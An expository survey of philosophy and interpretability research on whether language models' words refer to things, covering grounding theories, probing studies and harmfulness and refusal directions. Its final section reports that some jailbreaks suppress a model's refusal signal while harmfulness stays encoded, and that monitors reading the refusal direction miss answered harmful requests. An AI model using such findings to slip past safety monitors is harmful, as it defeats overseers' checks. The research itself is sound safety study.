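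Hattiangadi and Schoubye also have to explain why the text is so useful if it is meaningless. They compare it to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to look like an English sentence. A reader can't help giving the trail a meaning, in effect pretending that an English speaker wrote it. They call this kind of meaning ersatz meaning. Readers of a chatbot's answers do the same, and since they choose the interpretation that makes an answer relevant and likely to be true, they often learn something.

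A model's output resembles English because the model was trained on English, whereas an ant's trail could resemble it only by accident. In 2024, Lederman and Mahowald suggested that a photocopy is a better comparison. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has a meaning even though the photocopier intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a photocopier preserves meaning only because it preserves the text. They imagine people who speak a language with the same sentences as English but very different meanings. A model trained on these people's writing would have the same weights and produce the same output as one trained on English, which suggests that a model responds to the statistics of text and not to its meaning.

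On the inheritance view, two models with identical weights could refer to different things. Putnam described a similar case, in which two people are alike in every thought and habit but live on planets with different liquids in the rivers. Many philosophers accept that "water" refers to a different liquid for each person, because the word has a different history on each planet.

### Reference without any intentions

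Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further than Mandelkern and Linzen. In their book *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), they argue that we can't apply theories of reference designed for humans to machines until we remove whatever is peculiar to humans, which they think includes intentions. This leaves a pure form of externalism, the view that facts outside a speaker's mind help to fix what her words refer to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye quote them as saying that a system can denote an object if that object is the dominant causal source of a set of information the system received in training. Lucy's information can therefore be about Peano even if all of it is false, provided that he is its main source.

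Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that many people can share a name, as the millions of people called Muhammad do. Suppose a name refers to the dominant source of what a model has learned about it, and for "Muhammad" that source is a famous boxer. Then a model that tells another Muhammad his credit score is referring to the boxer. This is a good objection to a theory that assigns one referent to each name. It is weaker if we apply the theory to the model's activations, which can differ between a conversation about boxing and one about a bank account.

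Their other, more fundamental objection is that most effects don't represent their causes. Smoke, for example, is caused by fire but doesn't represent it. So a causal theory needs some further condition to pick out the effects that do represent their causes.

### A history of selection

Coelho Mollo and Millière find this further condition in teleosemantics, a family of theories on which the content of a state depends on its function. They hold that an internal state refers to something in the world if it meets two conditions:

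- The state carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long and indirect causal chain.
- Evolution, learning or training has preserved the state because it carries this information, which gives the state the function of carrying it.

The idea of function comes from biology. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Its function is to pump, because earlier hearts kept animals alive by pumping. A heart that thumps without pumping is malfunctioning.

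This also lets teleosemantics explain how a representation can be wrong. A frog will snap at a small dark pellet because the pellet puts its visual system in the same state as a fly would. That state has the function of detecting flies because it helped earlier frogs survive by leading them to flies. When a pellet triggers the state, it misrepresents the pellet as a fly.

Training also selects internal states, by strengthening those that improve a model's output. But a model learns to predict the next token, and success at this seems to depend on text alone. Coelho Mollo and Millière call next-token prediction the model's proximate function, and argue that the model can serve further functions through it, such as giving true answers.

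People who think a model trained on text can refer to things in the world cite preference tuning as their main evidence. Developers ask people to choose between pairs of replies, then adjust the model to make the chosen replies more probable. If people always choose the more accurate reply, an internal state that carries information about how much paracetamol a child's liver can process will help produce the chosen replies. Training preserves the state for that reason, so the state has the function of carrying that information. When it leads to a wrong dose, it has misrepresented something about the liver, not merely failed to match a pattern in text.

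They also argue, more tentatively, that predicting text can be enough for a model to refer to things in some limited domains. A model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game will do better if some of its states track the board position. Harm has no such fixed rules, so this argument gives less support to the idea that a model could learn to refer to harm before preference tuning.

Coelho Mollo and Millière have changed their argument since their 2023 preprint, where they based their optimism on two recent developments, reinforcement learning from human feedback (a method of preference tuning) and models' ability to learn a task from examples in a prompt. In the February 2026 version, they claim that both conditions are within reach of language models, for their internal states as well as their outputs. Their blog post about this version presents fine-tuning for norms such as accuracy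 and harmlessness as the most straightforward route. They have also become less sure that a theory designed for animals is the right one for neural networks. And since many assistants now combine a model with search tools, memory and other programs, they leave open whether the model or the whole combination refers.

Coelho Mollo and Millière still consider images and bodies neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. They aren't necessary if the arguments above work, because a model can then meet both conditions with text alone. Nor would they be sufficient. If the cable between the islands had also carried photographs, the octopus could have learned which patterns of dots go with the signal for "coconut", but the patterns would just have been more signals. Coelho Mollo and Millière say the same about a model that takes in pixels, and about a language model that passes commands to a robot's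 separate controller. In their view, reference depends on whether training has selected internal states for information that guides successful behaviour. They think that some recent robots may meet this standard, because developers train a single network on what the robot sees, what it does and whether it succeeds.

A reader commenting on the post points out that engineers also tune industrial controllers until the controllers' internal states guide them well. By this theory, a heating controller's state would refer to the temperature of the room. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept that, because they claim only that models' states refer. They explicitly don't claim that models understand anything or have minds.

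### Is the selection of the right kind?

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, accepts that the theory works for frogs but denies that it carries over to language models. A frog goes hungry if its detector fails, so the world its states represent is also the world that selects them. A language model faces no such test, because its training preserves whatever produces text that people approve of. Even when raters reward accuracy, they are judging a piece of writing, and the model has contact with the world only indirectly, through them.

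Guide dogs are a useful comparison. A trainer rewards a dog when they judge that it has stopped correctly at a kerb, so the dog never has to learn by being hit by a car. The training still gives the dog states with the function of detecting kerbs, because the trainer's rewards depend on where the kerbs are. So it doesn't seem to matter that someone else's judgement selects these states, as long as that judgement reliably follows the facts.

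Unlike a language model, a guide dog can see the kerb, and Cojocariu's second and better objection rests on this kind of difference. A fly crossing a frog's field of view controls the frog's detector, which stops firing when the fly leaves. Fires are among the distant causes of a language model's weights, but no fire controls the model's states while it runs. Cojocariu calls the frog's relation causal coupling and the model's causal ancestry. He illustrates the difference with settlers who take a language model from Earth to Mars. The settlers soon stop using "outside" for a place with fresh air, because going outside would kill them. The model keeps suggesting a walk outside to relax until someone trains it on the settlers' writing.

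The suggestion is a dangerous mistake on Mars because "outside" refers to what is beyond the airlock. If the model's states were only about text from Earth, they would still be accurate.

Cojocariu's contrast also leaves out the person using the model. When the parent types that her daughter's skin has turned yellow, the child's liver is one cause of that sentence, and so of the assistant's activations. If the child were well, the parent would have typed something else. This link depends on the parent's report and can easily fail, but a doctor giving advice over the telephone has no better link to the patient. An assistant answering someone is therefore more closely connected to the world than its training data alone would suggest.

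Cojocariu would not accept this as grounding, because he holds that language only coordinates with a connection that an organism has already formed with things by living among them. He concludes that no test conducted in language could distinguish a grounded system from one that has only mastered language. If he is right, an assistant's answers about a dose would not reveal whether it is grounded.

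### What would "harm" refer to?

Cases of harm needn't share any physical feature, whereas Peano was one man and the liver is one kind of organ. The closest example Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss is "democracy", which people learn from one another through social practices. "Harm" might refer to a property that actions have regardless of what anyone thinks, to a community's judgments, or to nothing fixed.

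On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, the word "harm" refers to nothing when an assistant uses it. A parent who reads the assistant's sentence "this dose could harm her" supplies the meaning. An instruction to avoid harm still has a meaning, because a person wrote it, and it can change what the assistant does. But no state inside the assistant could represent harm, accurately or inaccurately.

On the inheritance view, a model's word "harm" refers to whatever English speakers have used it for. People now say that thalidomide was harming babies even while doctors thought it was safe, which suggests that the word refers to a property rather than to whatever people judge harmful at the time. That property depends partly on custom, as when not tipping a waiter harms him because tips are expected, but people can also be wrong about what the custom is.

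English speakers form many communities, which can use the same term differently. A lawyer may use "harm" for damage that a court can remedy, while a moderator of an online forum may call a post "harmful" if it breaks the forum's rules. In search marketing, "user intent" means the category of a query, such as whether the person wants to buy something. A model learns from all of these communities, so a general tendency to use words as English speakers do doesn't determine which community's use it follows. The conversation has to determine that, much as being in Toronto determines what a speaker can mean by "boot".

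Cappelen and Dever's principle gives an odd result if we extend it from objects to properties. If most of what a model has read about harm goes back to physical injuries, then injuries are the dominant causal source. "Harm" would then refer to physical injury, and stealing someone's wallet would not count as harm.

Under teleosemantics, the answer depends on how developers train the model. Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of replies, one harmful and one harmless. In 90 pairs, the harmful reply has alarming wording, and the raters reject it. In the other 10, the harmful reply is calm but gives the wrong dose because of a misplaced decimal point, while the harmless reply bluntly warns about liver failure. The raters notice the wrong dose in 4 of these pairs and reject the blunt reply in the other 6. An internal state of the model would agree with the raters on 94 of the 100 pairs if it tracked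 harm, 96 if it tracked alarming wording, and all 100 if it tracked what raters reject.

| What the state tracks | First 90 pairs | Other 10 pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| Alarming wording | 90 | 6 | 96 |
| What raters reject | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Training would favour a state that tracks wording over one that tracks harm. If training preserved the state for that reason, the state would refer to alarming wording. Letting the calm reply pass would then not be an error, just as it is not a malfunction when a smoke alarm stays silent during a gas leak. If the raters looked up every dose and caught 8 of the 10 errors, a state that tracks harm would score 98 and one that tracks wording would score 92. So on this theory, more careful raters make an assistant better at detecting harm and can also change whether it has a state that refers to harm at all.

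The last row is harder to deal with. A state that tracks what raters reject agrees with them however good or bad their judgment is, so it might seem that preference tuning can produce only states about raters' verdicts. There is an old dispute of the same form about whether a frog's state represents flies or merely small dark moving things. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that worries about which of several contents a state really has are misguided, because a theory of content should serve scientific explanation and needs to be only as precise as the explanations are. That may be precise enough for frogs, but wherever raters go wrong, we need the more precise answer to predict whether an assistant will let through a wrong dose that is calmly worded.

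The raters who judge whether an assistant understood a user's intent are usually not the users themselves, so they have to guess what the user wanted, just as the assistant does. In the earlier example, a quarter of the parents who ask for "the largest dose" have a child who has already drunk from the bottle. If raters always assume the more common case, that the child has a fever, training will favour a state that tracks what a typical rater would take the request to mean. The assistant will then treat every parent who asks as if their child had only a fever. Developers could get closer to users' own intent by asking them afterwards what they wanted and rewarding the replies that fitted.

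## What do experiments show about how models connect words to things?

Philosophers disagree about what would connect a model's words to things, but some kinds of connection would have effects that experiments can test for. For example, a model might predict the word "book" more confidently when there is a book in the scene, or the layout of its activations for city names might match the layout of the cities. Most of these experiments use concrete nouns and simple facts because researchers can easily check the answers.

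### Two tokens for every word

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on transcripts of children talking with adults. The transcripts contain speech and notes about the scene, such as "takes book from mother". The researchers gave each word two unrelated tokens, one for scene notes and one for speech. Before training, the two tokens for "book" are as different as the tokens for "book" and "giraffe", so the model can connect them only through training.

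In a typical test, the scene note is that a child asked for a new book. The child then says "I love this", and the model has to predict the next word. In the control condition, the note mentions some other object, such as a toy. The measure is surprisal, −log P, which is high when the model gave the right word a low probability. For a noun v, the grounding information gain is

G(v) = (1/NM) Σₙ Σᵤ [s(v | cₙ, u) − s(v | cₙ, v)],

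where s(v | cₙ, u) is the surprisal of the spoken word v in template n when the scene note contains the scene token for u. There were 100 everyday nouns, so M, the number of mismatched nouns for each one, was 99. With N = 10 templates, this makes 990 comparisons per noun. The researchers repeated everything with five random seeds.

Suppose there is only one template and two mismatched nouns, and the model gives "book" a probability of 8% after a note about a book, 1% after a note about a toy and 2% after a note about a cup. With natural logarithms, the surprisals are 2.53, 4.61 and 3.91. The gain is the average of 4.61 − 2.53 and 3.91 − 2.53, which is 1.73. A gain of zero would mean the matching note made no difference.

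Wu and colleagues found a clear gain in Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, and in Mamba-2, a newer architecture that processes text through a running state. Surprisal after matching notes kept falling during training, while surprisal after mismatched notes soon levelled off at a high value. LSTMs, an older architecture, showed almost no gap when they read in only one direction. The researchers think this is because an LSTM compresses everything it has read into one state and can't look up an earlier item by its content.

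A model could get some of this gain by memorising which scene tokens and spoken words tend to occur near each other. To check, the researchers counted how often each noun's two tokens appeared in the same stretch of 512 tokens. Early in training, these counts predicted quite well which nouns had the largest gains. Later they predicted this less well, although the gains kept growing. This rules out the simplest explanation, but the count is crude, and a finer statistic about which words follow which might explain more of the gain.

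Scene tokens influence the prediction most in the middle of the network, in layers 7 to 9 of a 12-layer Transformer. This influence runs through attention heads, which bring information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. Wu and colleagues call a head an aggregate head if at least 30% of its measured influence runs from the matching scene token to the position just before the missing word. For example, after a note about a painting of a horse, one such head helped the model complete "my favorite animal is the".

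At the end of training, the average surprisal of the right word was 4.77. It rose to 5.62 when the researchers switched off the aggregate heads, about seven per test, but was 4.76 when they switched off the same number of random heads in the same layers. If the logarithms are natural, the rise of 0.85 means the right word became less than half as probable. The researchers had picked the aggregate heads for their influence on the word, so some damage was likely, but the control shows that switching off random heads in those layers doesn't have the same effect.

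### Words tied to cues

The scene notes are part of the model's input. If a novelist had made up all the transcripts, and no child or toy had ever existed, a model trained on them would have learned the same links and had the same gain. The experiment therefore shows that a model can tie a word to a cue, but it was the person who watched the scene and wrote the note who tied that cue to a real book. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that we can view their text experiments as a study of "symbol binding", or how symbols connect with one another.

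Another version of the experiment used photographs. A separate vision network, trained only on images, turned each patch of a photograph into a vector, and the language model received these vectors in place of scene notes. For the mismatched condition, software repainted the part of the picture that showed the object. The gain was smaller than with scene notes but still clear. Switching off heads that drew at least 90% of their image influence from the object's patches raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.40, while switching off random heads raised it to 7.87.

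This is closer to what Harnad asked for, because light from a real object produced the photograph, and no person had to describe the object. But the patches are still only inputs, like the photographs in Coelho Mollo and Millière's version of the octopus story. The experiment shows a route by which information about a thing can reach a word, which meets part of their requirement for reference. It doesn't show that training preserved the route for the information it carries about the thing.

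### Maps and dates

Other experiments examine what structure a text-trained model has when its input contains no scene. Studies from 2021 found that models arrange colour words and spatial terms much as people perceive them. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama-2 models the names of 39,585 places and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations. They also trained probes to predict dates, such as the years in which historical figures died.

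The probes' scores are R² values, which measure the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. On names not used to train the probes, those for the largest model scored 0.91 for places around the world and 0.84 for years of death, but only 0.36 for places within New York City.

Gurnee and Tegmark realised that a probe could produce a map even if the model had none. If the model represented only which country each place is in, the probe could learn each country's location from its training labels and put every place at the centre of its country. To test this, they left a whole country out of the probe's training data. The probe then tended to put that country's places in the right direction, though not at the right position. They called this weak evidence that the model had learned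 more than country membership.

Later comparisons have weakened the case for a map. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated the analysis with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that occur near it. Although no network processed the names, predictions from the average of the word vectors in each name still reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for years of death.

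Barenholtz also used vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, so that Paris in Texas and Paris in France had separate ones. These reached 0.79 for places, compared with about 0.89 for Llama-2-7B on the same items. Llama-2's typical error was also much smaller, at about 760 km instead of 2,450 km. But always guessing the average position of a place's country reaches 0.96. Within countries, Llama-2's predictions correlated only weakly with the true positions, at 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, no kind of vector or activation gave useful predictions for them.

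Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes measuring every probe against a floor, the score that simple features of the input can already reach. For place names, the simple features were short runs of letters, since spelling often reveals a language and so a region. They gave a floor of 0.61 for places around the world. The largest Llama-2 model then covers

(0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) = 77%

of the distance between the floor and a perfect score. In New York, the floor was 0.33, so the model's 0.36 tells us very little.

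Garg concludes that the world map holds up, while Barenholtz is much more doubtful. The main difference is the baseline. With Barenholtz's article vectors as the baseline instead of spelling, Llama-2-7B covers only about half of the remaining distance. Both comparisons are fair, but the spelling baseline tests whether the model goes beyond how a name is spelled, while the article vectors test whether it goes beyond the words the name appears with.

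Neighbouring towns share a language, a climate and a government, so their names appear in similar contexts. Activations that a model builds from these associations still carry information about where a town is, so this evidence doesn't show that they are only about words. The comparisons do cast doubt on what the activations represent, which may be closer to "in Poland" than to "52° north, 21° east".

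Probes also can't show whether a model uses the information they find. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers moved a model's activations for a place, such as Tokyo, towards or away from the values that matched its true coordinates. Moving them closer didn't improve the model's predictions much, perhaps because the model was already near the limit of its abilities. There is better evidence that models use information about relations between objects described in a prompt. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers steered a model's activations along a direction for "above", and its answers changed to match in all 100 cases.

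### The board in an Othello model

Board games let researchers compare a model's internal states with a situation they know completely. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and a move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps. In 2022, Li and colleagues reported that they could read the state of the board from the activations of a model trained on lists of moves, even though the model had never received a picture of the board.

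A linear probe that labels each square black, white or empty gets only 74% of squares right. This is below Garg's floor of 80%, the score of a simple method that records who placed each disc and ignores flips. Nanda and colleagues had found in 2023 that a linear probe does far better if it labels discs as "mine" or "theirs", from the point of view of the player about to move. That probe gets 99% right, against a floor of 81% for the same labels. So the activations do contain the effect of flips, but relative to the player whose turn it is.

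The experimenters first labeled the discs as black or white, but the model represented them differently. A probe for a human category can therefore fail even when the model tracks the facts the category describes. Othello's rules made it easy to think of another way to label the discs, but most of the concepts we would like to find in a language model have no such rules to suggest alternatives.

### Predicting orbits without mechanics

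Even a model whose activations contain the board may not rely on it when learning something new. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test this with an "inductive bias probe". They give every possible board a random label, 0 or 1, train the model further on a small set of games with these labels, and check its answers for other games. They repeat this with many random labellings. If the model generalises in terms of the board, move lists that lead to the same board should always get the same answer, and lists that lead to different boards should often get different ones.

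The Othello models did poorly. A Transformer trained to predict moves scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, where 1 is perfect. The same network without this training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves hadn't helped. Models were especially likely to confuse two boards that allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained a model to draw the board, it often put discs in the wrong places but still got the set of legal moves right, so it had recovered enough of the board for its original task of predicting moves.

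In their best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a Transformer to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them.

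The predicted forces were poor. When software searched for a formula that fitted them, it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which has no physical meaning. The software found the correct law every time when it used predictions from a comparison model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities.

This comparison is a little unfair, because a planet's mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun. The orbits therefore contain very little information about the planet's mass, and perhaps no model could have worked out the force from them. But the lack of information about mass can't be the whole explanation, because three of the five formulas also leave out the distance, which the model could get from the coordinates in its input.

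The model's states in this experiment may well refer to positions, even if none of them refers to force. Kepler could predict orbits before anyone had a theory of gravity, and his calculations were still about planets. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that a model has any particular concept that would explain them. Anyone who infers a concept from good predictions should test the model on a new task that requires that concept.

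### Matching words with pictures

In other experiments, researchers have compared a language model that has processed only text with a vision model that has processed only images. They found that the language model's vectors for words and the vision model's vectors for pictures can have a similar arrangement. For instance, the vectors for "dog" and "wolf" may be close together in the language model, and the vectors for photographs of dogs and wolves may be close together in the vision model.

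If the arrangements are similar enough, a single matrix W can turn word vectors into picture vectors. To find W, a researcher can take known pairs, each with a vector x for a word and a vector y for pictures of the thing it names, and choose the W that brings Wx closest to y on average. She then applies W to the vector for a word she left out, such as "giraffe", and checks whether the result is nearest to the vector for pictures of giraffes.

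Eichholtz's *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics* discusses the philosopher Anders Søgaard's proposal that a system with such a mapping could ground its words in representations of the things themselves. Eichholtz objects that methods for finding the mapping contaminate the system with meaning from outside, that similar geometry isn't what makes something a representation, and that the vectors lack the right kind of history with the things they are supposed to be about.

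The contamination is easy to see when a person supplies the pairs, because she has already told the system which words go with which things. Matching words to things without her pairs brings back a version of Putnam's problem. Suppose the vectors for four words form a square, and the picture vectors for four kinds of object form an identical square. The squares fit together in eight ways that preserve every distance, but only one can match every word to its own object. Real arrangements have thousands of points and are far less regular, so the right match may stand out. Even then, geometry has only helped us find the match, and something else has to make it the right one.

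Resemblance isn't enough for reference. If two towns happen to have the same street plan, a map of one fits the other equally well, but it is a map of the town that the surveyor measured. Resemblance isn't necessary either, since "Paris" refers to Paris without resembling it. A close match between two separately trained networks is therefore not the same as reference, but it is good evidence of a common cause. The match would be hard to explain unless the same things had shaped both the text and the photographs. Eichholtz's conclusion that aligning vectors is a dead end for the grounding problem therefore seems too strong.

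Resemblance may also matter more when a system uses it. For example, a walker who relies on a map gets lost if someone moves a river on it. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* looks for similar interventions that make a model's states fit the world better or worse, to see whether its performance changes too. The Tokyo experiment attempted this kind of intervention, with a modest result.

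### What would a convincing test need?

These experiments measure different things, and it is easy to mistake success on one measure for success on all of them. Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, propose that anyone who claims a system's symbols have meaning should first state what each symbol is supposed to mean, and then report separately on several points:

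- Do the parts that connect symbols to meanings belong to the system, and did it acquire them by learning?
- Does each word, and each combination of words, have the meaning it should?
- Does success fall when the experimenter disables the mechanism that is supposed to produce it?
- Did training keep that mechanism because it contributed to success?
- How much does the meaning shift when the input or the internal state changes slightly?
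- Does the system build the meanings of new combinations from the meanings of their parts?

One demonstration uses a simulated agent that follows two-word commands on a plane of 10 by 10 units. RED WEST, for example, means the point one unit west of the red landmark. The agent's interpretations of single words were off by at most 0.098 units. But its interpretation of RED WEST, which the researchers had kept out of training, was off by 0.58 units, more than the 0.5 they allowed. Adding the agent's interpretation of "red" to its interpretation of "west" would have given an acceptable point. The agent had therefore interpreted both words well but failed to combine them, a failure that an average score would have hidden.

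The agent carried out seven of its eight commands. With the mechanism for direction words disabled, it carried out none, so the mechanism's contribution was 7/8 − 0/8 = 0.875. This shows what the mechanism does now, but not why training kept it. Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for reference, and the second concerns this training history, which no test on a finished model can establish. Quigley and Maynard suggest retraining the system with different rewards to see whether the mechanism still appears, but they didn't do this.

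By these standards, the maps and the scene notes are different kinds of evidence. A probe shows that coordinates are available in the activations, but the researcher who trained the probe supplied the step from activations to coordinates. Wu and colleagues needed no such step because they measured the model's own predictions. They showed that particular heads contribute to those predictions. But the model succeeded in their experiment by predicting a word. Training may have kept those heads because they link one token with another, whether or not either token corresponds to anything in the world.

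A convincing test of whether a system connects the word "cup" to cups would need a task that depends on cups, such as fetching one. Some cups would need to be in bathrooms, and some kitchens would need to have none, because otherwise an internal state that tracked kitchens would do nearly as well as one that tracked cups. The experimenter would disable the mechanism that seems to track cups and check that the system then fails with cups but not with spoons. She would also need to retrain the system with a reward that no longer depended on cups, to see whether the mechanism still developed.

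Quigley and Maynard propose an experiment, which nobody has yet run, to compare two systems that are equally good at connecting words with images. One would learn by matching images with captions and the other by acting in an environment. They predict that the system that learned by acting would depend less on cues that merely correlate with the right caption.

### Beyond concrete nouns

The 100 nouns in the children's transcripts include "duck", "spoon" and "sofa". The most abstract are probably "game" and "money", but an observer can still record a board or coins in a scene note. "Justice" and "permission" have no obvious scene token. Quigley and Maynard suggest testing a word like "justice" against the inferences it supports or the social norms for its use, instead of against objects. That makes a test possible, but the researcher must then defend her choice of inferences or norms, and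 people disagree about those far more than about what counts as a duck or a spoon.

Pain and emotion are in between, because they are real states that nobody can photograph directly. A 2026 study by Tagliabue and colleagues found a direction in 25 language models that separates sentences about painful situations from similar sentences about fear, sadness or nothing in particular. When Barenholtz repeated the study, averaged word vectors also separated the sentences, though less accurately. Given a random painful sentence and a random painless one, the word vectors score the painful one higher 85% to 88% of the time, and the language models do so 91% to 100% of the time. The models were also better at separating pain from intense pleasure.

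Barenholtz found the same pattern with stories written to convey an emotion without naming it. A story about grief that never uses the word can still mention a funeral and tears, and word vectors can capture those cues. Much better evidence would come from texts that have almost the same wording but describe different facts, such as two versions of a story in which changing a single number turns a safe situation into a desperate one.

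Researchers have also claimed to read a user's age, gender and education from a model's activations. Garg shows that a simple classifier working from the words of the conversation did about as well, with 92% to 98% accuracy. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes, so results from them can't show whether the model represents anything about the user beyond their wording.

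Research on truth is the best link so far between concrete nouns and abstract concepts. Truth is abstract, but whether a statement is true usually depends on the world, and researchers can check it. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark reported directions in language models that separate true statements from false ones. Garg tested whether wording could explain this. Wording was enough within a set of statements about which of two numbers is larger, where a classifier that used only the wording got at least 97% right. But when Garg tested the classifier trained on those statements on a second set, about what Spanish words mean in English, it scored 49%, no better than chance. Probes on the model's activations, trained and tested on the same two sets, scored 97%.

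Statements about arithmetic and Spanish vocabulary share very little wording, so the activations must contain something more general that true statements have in common. This might be truth, or it might be agreement with what people generally write, because people settled long ago whether these statements are true.

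## How do language models represent harm and user intent?

Harm is harder to isolate in language models than truth. Researchers who study truth can pick statements whose truth has little to do with how the model responds. But developers train assistants to refuse harmful requests, so in ordinary data the model refuses nearly every request that people would call harmful. An internal state that separates these requests from the rest could represent harm or the refusal that the model is about to write.

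### Harmfulness and refusal

Suppose a model's activations had only two numbers, one that rises with the harm a request could do and one that rises with the model's tendency to refuse it. A request for a poison, which the model refuses, has the activation (1, 1), and a request for a soup recipe, which it answers, has (0, 0). The concept direction from the soup request to the poison request is (1, 1), so a request's score along it is the sum of its two numbers. A harmless request that the model refuses (0, 1) and a harmful request that it answers (1, 0) both score 1, so the score can't be used to tell harm from refusal. A researcher can't discover this problem from her original two examples, because harm and refusal always occur together in them.

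Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, therefore studied the mismatched cases. They recorded activations at two points in three small open models, Llama2-chat-7B, Llama3-Instruct-8B and Qwen2-Instruct-7B. The first point is the last token of the user's request. The second is a few tokens later, after the formatting that marks the end of the request and just before the model starts to reply.

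Researchers found a model's average activation for harmful requests that it refused and for harmless requests that it answered. They did this at two points, at the end of the request and after the formatting that follows it. They then compared these averages with the activations for harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused. At the end of the request, most of the harmful requests were closer to the harmful average, and most of the harmless ones were closer to the harmless average. After the formatting, requests instead grouped by whether the model would refuse them.

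This gave the researchers a harmfulness direction, which runs from harmless to harmful requests at the first point, and a refusal direction, which runs from answered to refused requests at the second. In Llama2, the two directions were nearly at right angles, with a cosine of about 0.1. Steering along either direction could still make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama3, the harmfulness direction made the model refuse up to 94% of them, and the refusal direction up to 100%. In the other two models, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction.

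Since both directions can cause refusals, Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which harm and refusal would produce different answers. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. Steering should lead to "No" if it only makes the model more likely to refuse, and to "Certainly" if it makes the model represent the request as more harmful. For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful requests, steering backwards along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but steering backwards along the refusal direction didn't.

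Zhao and colleagues note that earlier work often treated the refusal direction as if it represented harmfulness. This direction gives a low reading whenever the model is about to answer a harmful request, so a developer who monitors it to detect harm will miss the most important cases. The researchers also found that some known jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal high.

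### What is the harmfulness direction about?

Harding's test has three parts: information, use and possible error. To measure the information, we can use a classifier that Zhao and colleagues built from the harmfulness averages. It labels a request harmful if its activation is closer to the harmful average. These are its scores on the mismatched requests:

| Model | Harmless but refused | Harmful but answered |
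|---|---|---|
| Llama2 | 100% | 93.9% |
| Llama3 | 78.5% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2 | 91.6% | 54.6% |

The first column is good evidence that the state represents more than alarming words. The harmless requests come from a test set of innocent questions that sound dangerous, like "how to kill the lights in my room?", and the classifier got most of them right. The second column is much less encouraging for Llama3 and Qwen2, where the classifier missed more than 40% of the harmful requests. These were difficult cases, since the models had answered them, but they are also the cases where a monitor is most useful.

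Changing the harmfulness state changed the model's answer to the question about harm, which is evidence that the model uses that state. The evidence on error is incomplete, because the steering experiments turned correct judgements into wrong ones. Harding would instead start with harmful requests that the classifier missed and test whether raising the harmfulness state corrects the model's answer.

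Even if the state met all three criteria, it would be about a property of requests. No reasonable list of harmful requests would include the parent's question about paracetamol; the danger comes from a reply with a misplaced decimal point. A state that the model computes before it starts writing can't be about a mistake in the reply. To detect that kind of harm, researchers would have to compare activations while the model writes pairs of replies that differ only in the dose.

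Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness direction varies between categories of risk, while the refusal direction stays much the same. We might expect this if cases of harm share no simple feature. Their "harmfulness direction" may then be an average of several narrower states, and a new kind of harm might not register on it at all.

### Intent in a model's answers

We can measure how well a model responds to intent without looking inside it. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) does this by comparing a model's answers to different prompts. If we ask a model the same question many times, its answers form a distribution. Under the paper's strict definition, a model comprehends intent if prompts with the same intent always produce the same distribution of answers and prompts with different intents always produce different distributions.

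This is too strict for practical use, because a model that sometimes answers "3" and sometimes "three" hasn't misunderstood anyone. Kunievsky and Evans therefore define "sufficient" intent comprehension, in which an evaluator gives each answer a value and we compare only the values. If π(V | p) is the distribution of values for prompt p, the condition for any two prompts p and q is

π(V | p) = π(V | q) if and only if p and q have the same intent.

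Real models never meet this condition exactly, so Kunievsky and Evans measure how much of the variation in a model's answers comes from intent, how much comes from phrasing, and how much is left over. Suppose the parent wants to know either how long it takes to drive to a pharmacy or how long it takes to walk there. We phrase each question two ways and ask each version twice.

| Question | Answers (minutes) | Average |
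|---|---|---|
| "How long is the drive to the nearest pharmacy?" | 3, 5 | 4 |
| "By car, how far off is the closest pharmacy in minutes?" | 5, 7 | 6 |
| "How long is the walk to the nearest pharmacy?" | 11, 13 | 12 |
| "On foot, how far off is the closest pharmacy in minutes?" | 13, 15 | 14 |

The average is 5 minutes for driving, 13 for walking and 9 overall. Each intent's average is 4 minutes from the overall average, which gives a variance of 4² = 16. Each phrasing's average is 1 minute from the average for its intent, and each answer is 1 minute from the average for its phrasing, so these variances are both 1. The total variance is 18. Intent accounts for 16/18, or 89%, and phrasing and leftover variation account for just under 6% each.

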